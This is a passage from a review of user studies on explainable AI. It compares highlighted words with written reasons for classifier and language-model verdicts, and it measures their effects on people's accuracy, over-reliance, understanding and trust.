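The gap between the first two columns explains much of the pattern. On hotel reviews, each extra 10% of cases in which people blindly defer to the classifier adds 3.6 points of accuracy. On beer reviews it adds 0.2 points, and on toxic comments it subtracts 1.7. Equally persuasive highlights would therefore appear to help a lot on hotel reviews, make almost no difference on beer reviews and do harm on toxic comments.

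This does not explain why highlights made people follow the classifier more on hotel reviews but not on toxic comments. The studies differed in several ways at once, so the cause is unclear. People could not judge hotel reviews at all, so they had no opinion of their own to defend, while most people have firm views about insults. Carton and colleagues warned participants about the toxicity classifier, while Lai and Tan gave the relevant groups no information about the accuracy of the hotel review classifier. The toxicity classifier was also visibly poor, and its highlights disappeared whenever it called a comment harmless, whereas the hotel reviews always had ten highlighted words.

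The comparison group matters too. People in Bansal and colleagues' study could already use the confidence score to decide which verdicts to question, so the study might have found a benefit if it had compared highlights with a verdict alone. *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 review of such experiments, reports that most papers find explanations no better than simpler aids, like showing the AI's accuracy or confidence, and that explanations can even increase over-reliance.

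The experiments also paid participants differently. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could reach by accepting every verdict from a classifier that was 84% accurate. That gave people a reason to look for mistakes, much like the bonus rule in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment. Lai and Tan paid a fixed amount per correct answer, so accepting every verdict earned the most.

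Researchers could separate these causes by changing only the share of wrong verdicts and keeping the texts, display and pay the same, but none of the three experiments did that.

### Newer experiments with language models

Experiments with newer models show similar patterns. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The AI verdicts came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the researchers fixed their accuracy at 80%. GPT-4 also marked parts of the praise as meeting the standard. Nobody tested whether those parts had led to its verdicts, so the highlights may not have been faithful.

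Each participant judged 20 pieces of praise with each display. Weighting the two groups by size gives these averages:

| Display | Correct answers | Wrong answers when GPT-4 was right | Wrong answers when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise only | 70.5% | 24% | 53% |
| Verdict | 72.3% | 17% | 71% |
| Verdict and highlights | 73.5% | 15% | 72% |

Showing people GPT-4's verdict made them more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Adding highlights had no significant further effect on accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. An effect on accuracy would have been hard to detect, because people were 70.5% accurate and the model was 80% accurate, so deferring to it in an extra 10% of cases would raise accuracy by only about one percentage point.

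Averages can also hide differences between users. With highlights, the tutors rejected 20% of GPT-4's correct verdicts, while the other participants rejected 10%. The tutors were no better at the task when working alone, so their extra confidence in overruling GPT-4 lowered their accuracy. They followed fewer of its wrong verdicts (65% compared with 79%), but only four verdicts in each set of 20 were wrong.

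Highlights slowed these participants down, but not those who judged toxic comments. Tutors took 5.9 seconds per item with the verdict alone and 11.1 with highlights, while the other group's time rose from 6.9 to 12.6 seconds. Perhaps highlights save time only when they let people skip text, and a single piece of praise leaves little to skip. Half of the toxicity classifier's verdicts came with almost nothing to inspect, which may be why highlights didn't slow people in that task.

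*HoT* (2025) reports a faster but riskier result. People decided whether a language model's answer to a question was correct, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the model's written reasoning, and the other saw reasoning with highlights on the facts taken from the question. This task differs from judging a text with a classifier's help, but it also tests whether coloured words help people catch a model's errors.

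| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 62 | 47 |
| People right when the model was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| People right when the model was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

People accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights, up from 28% without. Highlights raised people's accuracy by 5.7 points on correct answers and lowered it by 17.4 points on wrong ones, so they improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. *HoT* points out that language models are usually right more often than wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, people would be 81.5% accurate with highlights and 78.2% without at these rates. Both are below the 90% they would get by accepting every answer, and the highlights would still make them worse at finding mistakes.

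An explanation can help people check an AI's output faster without making them less accurate. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested a display that linked each phrase of an AI-written summary to the passage it came from. When the summary contained an invented claim, people with the links answered questions about it correctly 70% of the time and took 1.8 minutes, compared with 12.5% and 2.9 minutes without them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that people checked AI answers faster when shown relevant passages from a source document, though it suggests sending people to the full document for complicated answers. Both displays gave people evidence to compare with the AI's claim, whereas coloured words in a beer review or a toxic comment only mark parts of the text that the person is already judging.

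## What readers infer from highlighted words

People can make better decisions just by deferring more often to a good classifier, even if they don't understand it, so some experiments test their understanding directly. The results also matter for trust, because faithful highlights can lead to deserved trust only if people interpret them correctly.

### Guessing the classifier's verdict

In forward prediction, a person sees a text, usually with an explanation, and guesses the classifier's verdict. The guess counts as correct if it matches the verdict, even when the verdict is wrong.

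People can do well at this by simply answering the original question themselves. Suppose the classifier is right about a share *p* of reviews, the person recognises the true sentiment in a share *h*, and their mistakes are independent. With two possible answers, the person's own opinion matches the verdict whenever both are right or both are wrong:

**matches = *p·h* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)**

With *p* at 0.8 and *h* at 0.85, the formula gives 71% for someone who has never seen the classifier at work. To remove this advantage, experimenters add texts that the classifier got wrong. If half of the verdicts are wrong, the formula gives 50% for any value of *h*.

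In 2017, Nguyen tested forward prediction, in which people guess a model's output, with a small neural network that classified 83% of film reviews and 94% of newsgroup posts correctly. Crowd workers saw each text with ten or twenty highlighted words and earned 3 cents per guess. The network had misclassified about 38% of the film reviews and 31% of the posts that the workers saw.

| How the highlighted words were chosen | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroup posts | Workers' confidence, film reviews (1 to 5) |
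|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 52% | 62% | 3.4 |
| LIME, 500 altered copies | 80% | 74% | 3.6 |
| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 85% | 76% | 3.7 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 87% | 74% | 3.7 |
| Sensitivity of the output to each word | 85% | 79% | 3.7 |

Faithful highlights clearly helped people guess the verdict, but random ones seem to have made their guesses worse. A worker who understood every film review and assumed that the network agreed would have guessed 62% of the verdicts correctly, while workers with random highlights guessed only 52%. They probably took the random words as evidence. The practice questions encouraged this, since they included simple reviews with only words like "brilliant" and "terrific" highlighted. Workers earned 3 cents a guess, so many may also have skipped most of the review.

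Workers hardly noticed the difference between random highlights and the best ones. Their accuracy on film reviews was more than 30 points lower with random highlights, but their confidence was only 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale.

The network's mistakes are the most informative cases, because people who relied on their own reading of the review would guess the network's label wrong. One negative review began by praising the comedian Steve Martin, then called the film disappointing. The network classified it as positive, and the highlighted words included "funniest" and "hilarious", which makes the error easy to understand. Across all the misclassified film reviews, workers who saw the ten words found by deletion correctly guessed the network's wrong label 81% of the time, compared with 47% for workers who saw ten random words.

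### Faithfulness scores and human guesses

Researchers usually test highlights by deleting words, since that costs far less than hiring people. Nguyen checked whether the two kinds of test agree. For each text, the paper compared how far the network's confidence fell as the top ten words were deleted with the share of workers who guessed the network's verdict. On film reviews the correlation was positive but modest, ranging from about 0.15 where the network was right to 0.37 for positive reviews that it had called negative. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts it was −0.16, so people guessed slightly worse when the highlights scored better on the deletion test.

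The deletion score, the network's confidence and the type of outcome together explained only 13% of the variation in workers' accuracy on film reviews. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because only five people judged each highlighted text, so accuracy on each one could take six values.

In another test, Nguyen replaced some of the ten highlighted words with random ones. Averaged over all the film reviews, correct guesses fell from 86% with no words replaced to 80% with two replaced, 76% with four, 74% with six and 65% with eight. With only two of the original words left, people still scored well above the 53% they reached with ten random words.

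Some highlights passed the deletion test and still misled people. In one film review that the network wrongly classified as positive, the highlighted words included "quentin" and "clint", which the network had learned to associate with good reviews. Most workers guessed "negative". In another case, the network confidently assigned an email from the atheism newsgroup to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "discussions". These words were more common in the Christianity group, and removing a few of them changed the verdict. But the workers could tell from the text that the email came from atheists, and the highlights gave them no reason to think the network had misclassified it. Nguyen suggests that also showing the words that counted against the verdict, such as "atheism", would have helped.

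### Taking the highlights away

These workers saw highlights on the same text for which they had to guess the classifier's verdict. A reader who sees "hilarious" highlighted in a negative review can work out that the verdict was "positive" without learning anything that applies to the next review.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed this shortcut. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The text classifier was a neural network that was right on 81% of one-sentence film reviews, and the test used equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts. Each student went through four stages:

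1. They studied 16 reviews with the true labels and the network's verdicts.
2. They guessed the network's verdicts on 16 or 32 new reviews.
3. They studied the first 16 again, now with explanations.
4. They guessed the verdicts on the same new reviews again, still without explanations.

In a second test, students guessed how the network would judge an altered version of a review. They guessed once after seeing the original review and the network's verdict on it, and again after seeing an explanation of that verdict.

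One group received LIME explanations, which listed five words with their estimated weights. Over both tests, these raised correct guesses on text by 1.0 percentage point from about 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9 to +11 points. None of the four other kinds of explanation, including one that combined all the methods, clearly improved guesses on text either. LIME did help when the network was predicting people's income from a table of facts about them, raising correct guesses by 11 points.

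The text result is too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. The study also had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so practice or fatigue could have changed the second score. If practice raised it, the explanations helped even less than the tiny gain suggests.

The paper gives examples of a success and a failure. The network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" large positive weights and "sucks" a small negative one. The altered version kept the two positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so a student could infer that the verdict would stay the same. With LIME or one of the other methods, five of six answers were right, up from three of six. For the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", LIME gave all five words it listed weights below 0.04. Replacing three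 of them flipped the verdict to negative, which nobody could have predicted from such small weights. The network presumably reacted to a combination of words, which a list of separate weights cannot show.

Some students said it was hard to remember in the guessing rounds what they had learned from the examples. Their ratings of the explanations also did not reliably track how well they guessed. Asked whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", they gave LIME the highest average on text, 4.8 out of 7. For reviews, rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct guess.

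### Rewriting reviews to change the verdict

Guessing verdicts may be too hard a task, since a person might learn that "my" counts towards "fake" and still be unable to predict the combined effect of a hundred words. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore added an easier task in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. After guessing the verdict on a hotel review, participants had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident. They watched its confidence change as they typed. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for instance, but they were not allowed to change what the review said about the stay.

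The study had 173 participants, about 25 per group, who each spent 90 minutes on it. To help people remember, a test review without highlights followed every two training reviews. The two classifiers were a logistic regression (88% accurate) and BERT (90%).

| Classifier and display during training | Verdicts guessed | Verdicts reversed in training | Verdicts reversed in test, without highlights |
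|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no highlights | 53% | 8% | 15% |
| Logistic regression, its own weights | 55% | 37% | 16% |
| BERT, no highlights | 57% | 15% | 12% |
| BERT, LIME | 56% | 14% | 8% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 57% | 24% | 14% |
| BERT, weights of a linear copy | 61% | 32% | 21% |
| BERT, weights of a linear copy and a word list | 56% | 41% | 32% |

No display significantly improved people's guesses. This result is stronger evidence than Hase and Bansal's, because participants averaged 7.5 edits per review and so saw the classifier's response to about 225 different texts. The study also included a linear model, whose highlights are as faithful as possible.

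People used those highlights well while they could see them, reversing 37% of verdicts compared with 8% for the group without highlights. Once the highlights were removed, the two groups were almost equal. People who had seen the highlights in training still lowered the classifier's confidence a little more in the test, by 8.9 points compared with 5.9. The paper reports this difference as significant, but the interval in its table runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

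Only the last display clearly helped people afterwards. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, highlighted words by that model's weights, and listed the 20 words that counted most towards each label. The linear model matched BERT's label on only 88% of new reviews, so it was not fully faithful, but its word list applied to every review. Readers can't tell from a highlight in one review whether the same word will matter to BERT in the next. For people who need to learn how a classifier generally behaves, a rough summary of the whole model may be more useful than an accurate explanation of one label.

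### Long words look more important

The experiments so far assume that people take the colours at face value. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption. The researchers showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word in a shade of red. Darker shades supposedly marked words that had mattered more to a sentiment classifier, but the researchers had chosen the shades at random, so that every kind of word appeared in every shade. The workers rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for how important it had been "to the model". If people read only the colour, nothing else about a word should affect its rating.

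Colour had by far the largest effect, but other properties mattered too. At the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers think longer words seem more important because their coloured area is larger. In the invented film review, "loved" has a slightly larger weight than "wonderful" (1.3 against 1.2). Since their shades would be nearly identical, a reader could easily think "wonderful" mattered more.

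Participants also rated strongly positive and strongly negative words higher than neutral ones in the same shade. They apparently confused what had mattered to the classifier with what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop a 3, unsure why punctuation would be important "even though the AI coded it as red color". A classifier's reliance on "Posting" or a full stop is a fault that highlights ought to expose, but readers are inclined to play down the importance of such words and punctuation.

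Readers gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and their ratings also depended on how dark a word was compared with its neighbours. The same shade can therefore mean different things to a reader in different sentences. Ratings also rose over the course of the experiment.

Two further studies checked how general these effects are:

| Property that changed ratings | English reviews, random shades (50 people) | German fact-checking, random shades (25 people) | English reviews, shades from integrated gradients (60 people) |
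|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Place in the sequence of sentences | yes | yes | no |
| Shade compared with other words | yes | no | yes |
| Strength of sentiment | yes | not tested | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |

Word length is the only irrelevant property that had an effect every time. Position in the sentence had an effect only in German, and the effect of sentiment did not reappear with real classifier scores, so neither is well established. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated the experiment with Wikipedia sentences and again found effects of word length, capital letters and place in the sequence, both with random shades and with shades from SHAP, another common method of scoring words.

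These distortions were small compared with the effect of shade. On the statistical scale Schuff and colleagues used for ratings, going from the palest to the darkest shade moved a word's rating by more than ten units, while word length moved it by less than one. Readers are unlikely to mistake a long, pale word for the decisive one. But many displays, including the one in the tweet experiment, use a single shade for all the chosen words, so the colour cannot correct a false impression that comes from length or meaning, although these studies did not test such displays.

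Some of the distortion is easy to remove. Word length no longer affected the ratings when a bar chart replaced the colours and gave every word equal space for its score, although people still judged each word by comparison with the others. The researchers also tried correcting the shades in advance, for example by darkening short words. This stopped ratings from drifting upwards over time, but word length then distorted them in a different way.

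### Good predictors that look wrong

Readers can also understand which word mattered and still find it absurd. Often they are right, as with "Posting", but some odd words are sound evidence. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, collected such words from logistic regressions trained on 200,000 Amazon reviews in each of five product categories. "Problems" predicted a positive review because satisfied customers write "no problems". "Fit" predicted a negative one because people mention fit mainly when a car part did not fit. "Minutes" predicted a positive review for car products ("5 minutes to install") but a negative one for pet products, where it typically described how soon something broke.

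In the main part of the study, 300 people each judged four of these words. Without help, they chose the right sentiment half the time, no better than chance. In only a quarter of their answers did they both choose the right sentiment and accept that an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. The classifiers correctly treated these words as strong evidence, since leaving out any one of them made the classifiers significantly less accurate.

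Showing people a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word made their answers more accurate, but they did not find the system more trustworthy than people who got no help did. Trust rose significantly when the chart came with example reviews or typical phrases such as "without any problems". People seem to have accepted the numbers without feeling they understood them, and they needed the phrases to see why the word made sense.

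This experiment showed words by themselves, which makes them more puzzling than they would be as highlights. In a review, the reader would see "no" right before "problems". The experiment also used only words expected to look odd, so it cannot show whether such words lower trust compared with obvious ones like "great".

Qu and colleagues used BART, a small language model from about 2020, to estimate how likely each of 600 words was to be positive, and the estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's intuitions. A designer could use such a model to flag, with little effort, highlights that need further explanation.

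### Do surprising words lower trust?

People may expect certain words to matter and trust the classifier less when it highlights others. This would explain why fewer people accepted a correct film-review verdict when its highlighted words looked odd. It also fits the difference between tweets, where random highlights lowered trust in the 76% accurate classifier, and hotel reviews, where people had few expectations about which words should matter.

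The account explains less well why stated trust in the 97% accurate tweet classifier dropped, because faithful and random highlights lowered it equally. Random words should have violated people's expectations more. Some of the random words were decisive, which should have reduced the difference between the two displays but not eliminated it.

If trust depends on readers' expectations, highlights that match human judgement should earn more of it than highlights computed from the model. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared the two for question answering. Participants read a passage, a question and an answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The highlights in the passage came either from other people or from one of two methods applied to BERT (integrated gradients or a version of relevance propagation). All participants were told the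 answers came from an AI. The human highlights overlapped with the computed ones by only 21%, and the computed ones were more scattered.

People rated the human highlights as more helpful, but they did not trust the AI more when they saw them. This is weak evidence against the account. The experiment divided 136 people among seven conditions, about 19 in each, so it was likely to detect only differences of nearly one standard deviation or more. Half of the answers were also wrong by design, and participants could check them against the passage. After several wrong answers, they may have decided how much to trust the AI regardless of the highlights.

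The people who trusted the AI most tended to perform worst. Highlights from integrated gradients received the lowest scores for helpfulness and trust, but the people who saw them made the most accurate judgements. The error rate also explains this pattern, because suspicion is useful when half of the answers are wrong. Pafla and colleagues call this the dilemma of explaining AI errors, since a convincing explanation helps when the answer is right and does harm when it is wrong.

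In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) marked passages in news articles by hand, an extreme form of plausible highlighting. Their explanations raised trust but also led crowd workers to trust the system blindly when it was wrong. Some versions of the system also included written explanations, so the highlights may not have caused these effects.

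Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) measured expectations most directly, although their study, *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, used no highlighted words. They asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a position. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate, and the other three were 40% too low. Half also saw a bar chart of how five facts, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score. After each applicant, participants reported whether the algorithm had returned a value they expected and how much they trusted it.

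Trust was 0.44 points higher with accurate scores than with inaccurate ones on a five-point scale. Accurate scores also violated expectations less, by 0.62 points, and each extra point of violated expectations was associated with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying 0.62 by 0.72 gives 0.45, so the difference in expectations could account for the whole difference in trust. The researchers conclude that inaccurate scores reduce trust because they violate expectations.

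That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment controlled only the accuracy of the scores. Participants answered the questions about expectations and trust together, and someone annoyed by a low score would probably answer both negatively. The results would look much the same if losing trust made people describe a score as unexpected.

The violated expectation also concerned the score rather than the reasons for it, and the study's findings about reasons fit the account poorly. The bar charts for the inaccurate scores contained obvious mistakes. One showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the CV on the same page listed an above-average grade. The researchers had designed these charts to help people notice that the score was wrong, but people who saw them stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw no chart. People also felt that they understood the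 algorithm better with the charts, which may have reassured them.

A fair test of highlights would use one classifier and two sets of reviews on which it is equally accurate. The words that actually determined the classifier's output would be obvious ones like "great" in the first set and surprising ones like "fit" in the second. If readers trusted the classifier less on the second set with highlights, but equally on both sets without them, the surprising words would be the cause. The word ratings from Qu and colleagues would make it easy to choose the reviews, but none of these studies ran the comparison.

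### Do people look at the highlights?

All of this assumes that people read the highlighted words. If only a share *a* of participants read them, the highlights change those readers' trust by *d* points on average, and the others are unaffected, then the average change across all participants will be *a·d*. For example, if half of the participants read the words, a fall of 0.6 points among readers would be measured as a fall of 0.3. Inattention therefore shrinks the measured effect, but it cannot create one or turn a rise into a fall.

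Direct evidence on attention is scarce, because most experiments record only answers and times. In the job-applicant study, ten of the 237 people who finished could not say correctly whether they had seen bar charts. That suggests nearly everyone notices an explanation, though they may not read it. Qu and colleagues mention an earlier study of their own in which people used highlighted sentences to check an algorithm's categories. Participants said they had ignored the highlights when they could not see why the sentences mattered. An odd highlight may thus make people lose interest in the explanation without changing their trust in the classifier.

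Inattention could explain why different sets of highlighted words have often produced the same result. On beer and book reviews, people did no better with phrases a researcher had picked than with words from LIME. On toxic comments, keywords from a separate model did about as well as highlights from the classifier itself. People who notice the colours but not the words would also respond the same way to faithful and random highlights, as participants did with the 97% accurate tweet classifier.

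In some studies, readers do seem to pay attention to the highlighted words. On hotel reviews, people followed the classifier more with real highlights than with random ones, so at least some of them must have read the words. When GPT-4 highlighted parts of a tutor's praise, people took almost twice as long per item as with the verdict alone, which suggests they weren't ignoring the highlights.

The editing experiment by Arora and colleagues gives the best record of what people did with highlights. The most strongly highlighted fifth of the words received between 32% and 49% of the edits, depending on the display and the kind of edit, compared with the roughly 20% expected if participants had ignored the colours. Participants earned 20 cents for each verdict they reversed, which gave them a good reason to look at the highlights. People who only have to click "offensive" or "not offensive"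 may look less.

Participants acted on LIME's highlights for BERT, but the highlights marked the wrong words to change. The highlighted words attracted more of the first edits than those from any other method, including 67% of the first substitutions. Yet people who saw these highlights reversed 14% of the verdicts, compared with 15% for people who had no highlights. Changing LIME's words also lowered BERT's confidence less than changing the words picked by integrated gradients.

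## Highlights compared with written reasons

Highlights show which words affected a verdict, but readers have to work out why those words mattered. A language model can instead write out the reasons, such as that a product review looks fake because the reviewer first says the toy was for a daughter and later says it was for a son. In studies, people strongly prefer written reasons to highlights, but written reasons have a much smaller effect on their decisions, and part of that effect is harmful.

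### A large preference for written reasons

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues recruited 166 online shoppers through Prolific for *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026). For each of six product reviews, participants saw a short list of reasons why the review was fake or genuine, next to a copy of the review with highlighted words. They then rated the two displays against each other from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better).

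| Quality compared | Average score |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | +1.33 |
| Understandability | +1.31 |
| Trust | +1.22 |
| Decision support | +1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | +1.04 |
| Less mental effort | +0.83 |

The researchers analysed the 996 ratings on each quality as if each came from a different person, but each person gave six, and one person's ratings tend to be similar. If the correlation between a person's ratings is ρ, the standard error should be larger by a factor of √(1 + 5ρ). In the worst case, where each person gave the same rating six times, the 95% confidence interval for trust widens from 1.16–1.29 to about 1.06–1.38. The mistake makes the result look more precise than it is, but the preference itself is not in doubt. The small number of reviews is a bigger limitation, because the six used may not represent reviews in general.

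It is less clear that the score of 1.22 measures trust. Trust correlated at .96 with decision support, .97 with understandability and .95 with satisfaction. People who liked the written reasons seem to have rated them higher on nearly everything. Naveed and colleagues call this a halo effect and advise caution about differences between the scales. The trust score is probably best read as another measure of which display people preferred.

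The study also had no condition without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either display raised trust. People would prefer the written reasons if those raised trust, but also if the highlights lowered it. Seeing the displays side by side may have strengthened the preference, because a few coloured words look sparse next to a complete argument.

"Decision support" was also self-reported. Participants said which display had helped them make a better decision, but the researchers did not count correct decisions. The AI classified all six reviews correctly, so nobody could be misled into accepting a wrong classification.

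The highlights were also at a disadvantage because they appeared on a copy of the review in lower case without punctuation, which is harder to read. Naveed and colleagues also point out that fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary, so single words explain little in this task. They expect highlights to do better where particular words matter more, as in judging whether a review is positive. They do not claim that written reasons are better in general.

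Participants' comments fit this. Many found the highlights confusing or arbitrary, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". A few liked how quickly they could read the highlights, and several wanted short written reasons with a few highlighted words.

### Nobody checked the written reasons

The written reasons and the highlights explained different programs. ChatGPT 5.0 produced both the verdicts and the written reasons, while the highlights came from applying relevance propagation to a separate fake-review classifier. Naveed and colleagues say they did not assess whether the explanations were faithful.

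The researchers did not design the written reasons to be faithful either. They first asked ten university graduates how they spot fake reviews, and the interviewees mentioned signs such as excessive detail, a promotional tone and a lack of criticism. The researchers put these signs into a prompt that told ChatGPT to give its verdict first and then justify it with at least two or three of them. A second prompt asked ChatGPT to turn the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". ChatGPT received only its earlier answer for this step, so it could not check the reasons against the review.

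The researchers asked for a convincing and trustworthy text, but nobody had adjusted the highlights for either purpose. The researchers then asked people which display was more convincing and increased their trust.

Some of the reasons are good. The toy review does contradict itself about who received the present, and any reader can check that. Others are doubtful. A reason ChatGPT gave for calling one e-book review fake was that it never mentioned the Kindle's screen or battery life. The verdict was correct, and the review was full of repeated sentences, but this reason was wrong because book reviews usually discuss the book, not the device.

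ChatGPT also used similar features to support opposite verdicts. It treated a spelling mistake as a sign of a real customer in two genuine reviews, but awkward grammar and punctuation as a sign of a fake in the toy review. If a program can use such mistakes to support either verdict, readers learn little about how it reached its verdict from seeing them in its explanation, although a person might reasonably weigh them differently in different reviews.

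### Trust ratings with a proper baseline

In a 2024 experiment on disinformation by Schmitt and colleagues, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judged eight news items with help from a simulated AI system that gave each item a truthfulness score. One group saw only the score, with no explanation. A second group also saw a readability rating and highlights marking emotional language and claims worth checking. A third saw the score and a short written justification. People prepared all the explanations, and there was no classifier for them to be faithful to.

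The paper is inconsistent about whether highlights raised trust. According to its results section, crowdworkers who saw highlights reported significantly more trust after each item than those who saw only the score (p < 0.01), and so did those who saw written reasons. According to its discussion, only written reasons raised trust significantly. The published test statistics support the results section. They imply that a randomly chosen crowdworker from the highlights group would report more trust than one from the score-only group about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. For written reasons, the figure is about 65%. Trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

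This is some evidence that highlights can raise stated trust compared with no explanation. But the researchers chose highlights that would be meaningful to readers, and the readability rating may have contributed. The trust score after each item was also based on only two statements, one of them "I understand what the AI-system does". An explanation can lead people to agree with that statement without trusting the system more.

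Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested adding written reasons to visual displays. In August 2026, 128 people rated seven displays, such as charts and heatmaps, with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 on five-point scales.

Only one of the seven displays used highlighted text, a biography from which a model predicted the person's job. Adding written reasons raised trust least for this display, by 0.14 points, which was not significant (p = .072). People already understood this display best, so the written reasons had less to add. But the gain did not differ significantly between displays, so the study does not show that written reasons help less with highlighted text than with charts.

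The texts sometimes did more than explain the display. In one, participants read that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of faulty circuit boards from 82% to 93%. This could reasonably increase a reader's trust in the system without improving their understanding of the heatmap. Truss and colleagues measured neither decisions nor actual understanding, and they acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may create only an illusion of understanding.

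### What people did with written reasons

The tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues is a better test, because it recorded decisions and included wrong verdicts. Besides the verdict-only and highlighting displays, each of the 95 participants used two displays with GPT-4's written reasons. Weighting the tutors and other participants by group size gives these averages:

| Display | Correct answers | Wrong answers when GPT-4 was right | Wrong answers when GPT-4 was wrong |
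|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 72.3% | 17% | 71% |
| Highlights | 73.5% | 15% | 72% |
| Written reasons | 73.7% | 14% | 77% |
| Highlights and written reasons | 74.9% | 12% | 78% |

Written reasons lowered under-reliance by about 3 percentage points and raised over-reliance by about 6 (p = .004 for each), averaged over displays with and without highlights. With written reasons, people followed GPT-4 more both when it was right and when it was wrong. Highlights lowered under-reliance by about 2 points (p = .134) and raised over-reliance by about 1 (p = .482). Neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy.

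Since GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 pieces of praise per display, the fall in under-reliance added about half a correct verdict per person, and the rise in over-reliance removed about a quarter of one. Accuracy rose by just over one percentage point, which could easily be chance. If these effects are real and hold for other models, written reasons would reduce accuracy with any model that is right less than about 66% of the time.

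The clearest difference between the formats is that people accepted more wrong verdicts when they had written reasons. Over-reliance was 5 points higher with written reasons alone than with highlights alone, with an estimated p-value of about 0.05. Under-reliance was only 1.5 points lower with written reasons, with an estimated p-value of about 0.3. The p-values of .004 and .134 don't show that written reasons reduced under-reliance more than highlights did, because neither comes from a direct comparison of the two displays. Both estimates are based on the published statistics and assume that the errors in the two effects are unrelated.

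Tutors and the other participants both took slightly less time per item with written reasons than with highlights. With written reasons, tutors took 10.3 seconds and the other participants took 11.9.

The tutors changed their behaviour more than the other participants did. They rejected 21% of GPT-4's correct verdicts when they saw the verdict alone, and 16% when they also saw written reasons. Their acceptance of wrong verdicts rose from 66% to 75%. Among the other participants, rejections of correct verdicts fell from 13% to 12%, and acceptance of wrong ones rose from 76% to 80%. Perhaps the tutors wanted an argument before they gave up their own opinion. However, the researchers did not test whether the two groups responded differently, so this pattern may be partly due to chance.

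As with the highlights, nobody checked whether GPT-4's written reasons described what had led to its verdicts. The experiment therefore shows how fluent reasons affect people's decisions, but not whether faithful ones would have the same effect.

In the disinformation experiment, crowdworkers across all three versions of the system were right 73% of the time before they saw the AI's score and 82% afterwards. The AI was right 75% of the time. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written reasons improved crowdworkers' performance most, bringing them close to the journalists. But the tests they report compare crowdworkers with journalists within each version. Journalists were significantly more accurate in the highlights group (p = .02) but not in the written-reasons group (p = .32). With only about ten journalists per group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that crowdworkers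 and journalists were equally accurate. Comparing crowdworkers across the three versions would be a better test.

Another difference is that the written justifications could include facts from outside the article, such as those on fact-checking websites, while highlights could only mark the article's text. Someone who learns that a quotation is invented has a much better reason to reject the article than someone who only sees it highlighted. If written reasons did help more, the extra facts may have been the cause.

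Two of the eight news items had wrong AI scores, and both crowdworkers and journalists became less accurate on those items after seeing the scores. Schmitt and colleagues write that written reasons led to blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. But their figures for the wrong scores combine all three versions, so they do not show how much the written reasons contributed to the drop in accuracy.

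*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more direct figures on how written reasons influence people. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. For AI-written texts, they were right 65.3% of the time when the explanation suggested an AI author, but only 37.3% of the time when it suggested a human author. Some of this gap may come from the texts themselves, since the texts with misleading explanations may also have looked more human.

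The misleading explanations often mentioned "colloquial idioms", and calling a text colloquial or emotional tended to push readers towards thinking a human wrote it. The people Naveed and colleagues interviewed relied on similar signs, taking plain wording and genuine emotion as evidence that a review was real. An explanation built from such signs will seem sensible to readers but may repeat their mistakes.

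Written reasons can also lead people to check less. *Show me the evidence* (Warren et al., 2026) let people inspect the evidence behind an AI's verdicts on factual claims. The study varied the type of explanation, how certain the AI was, and whether it was right. People used the evidence in every condition, but less often when they had a written explanation. They went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. But a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict gives readers no reason to look further.

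### Evidence from professionals

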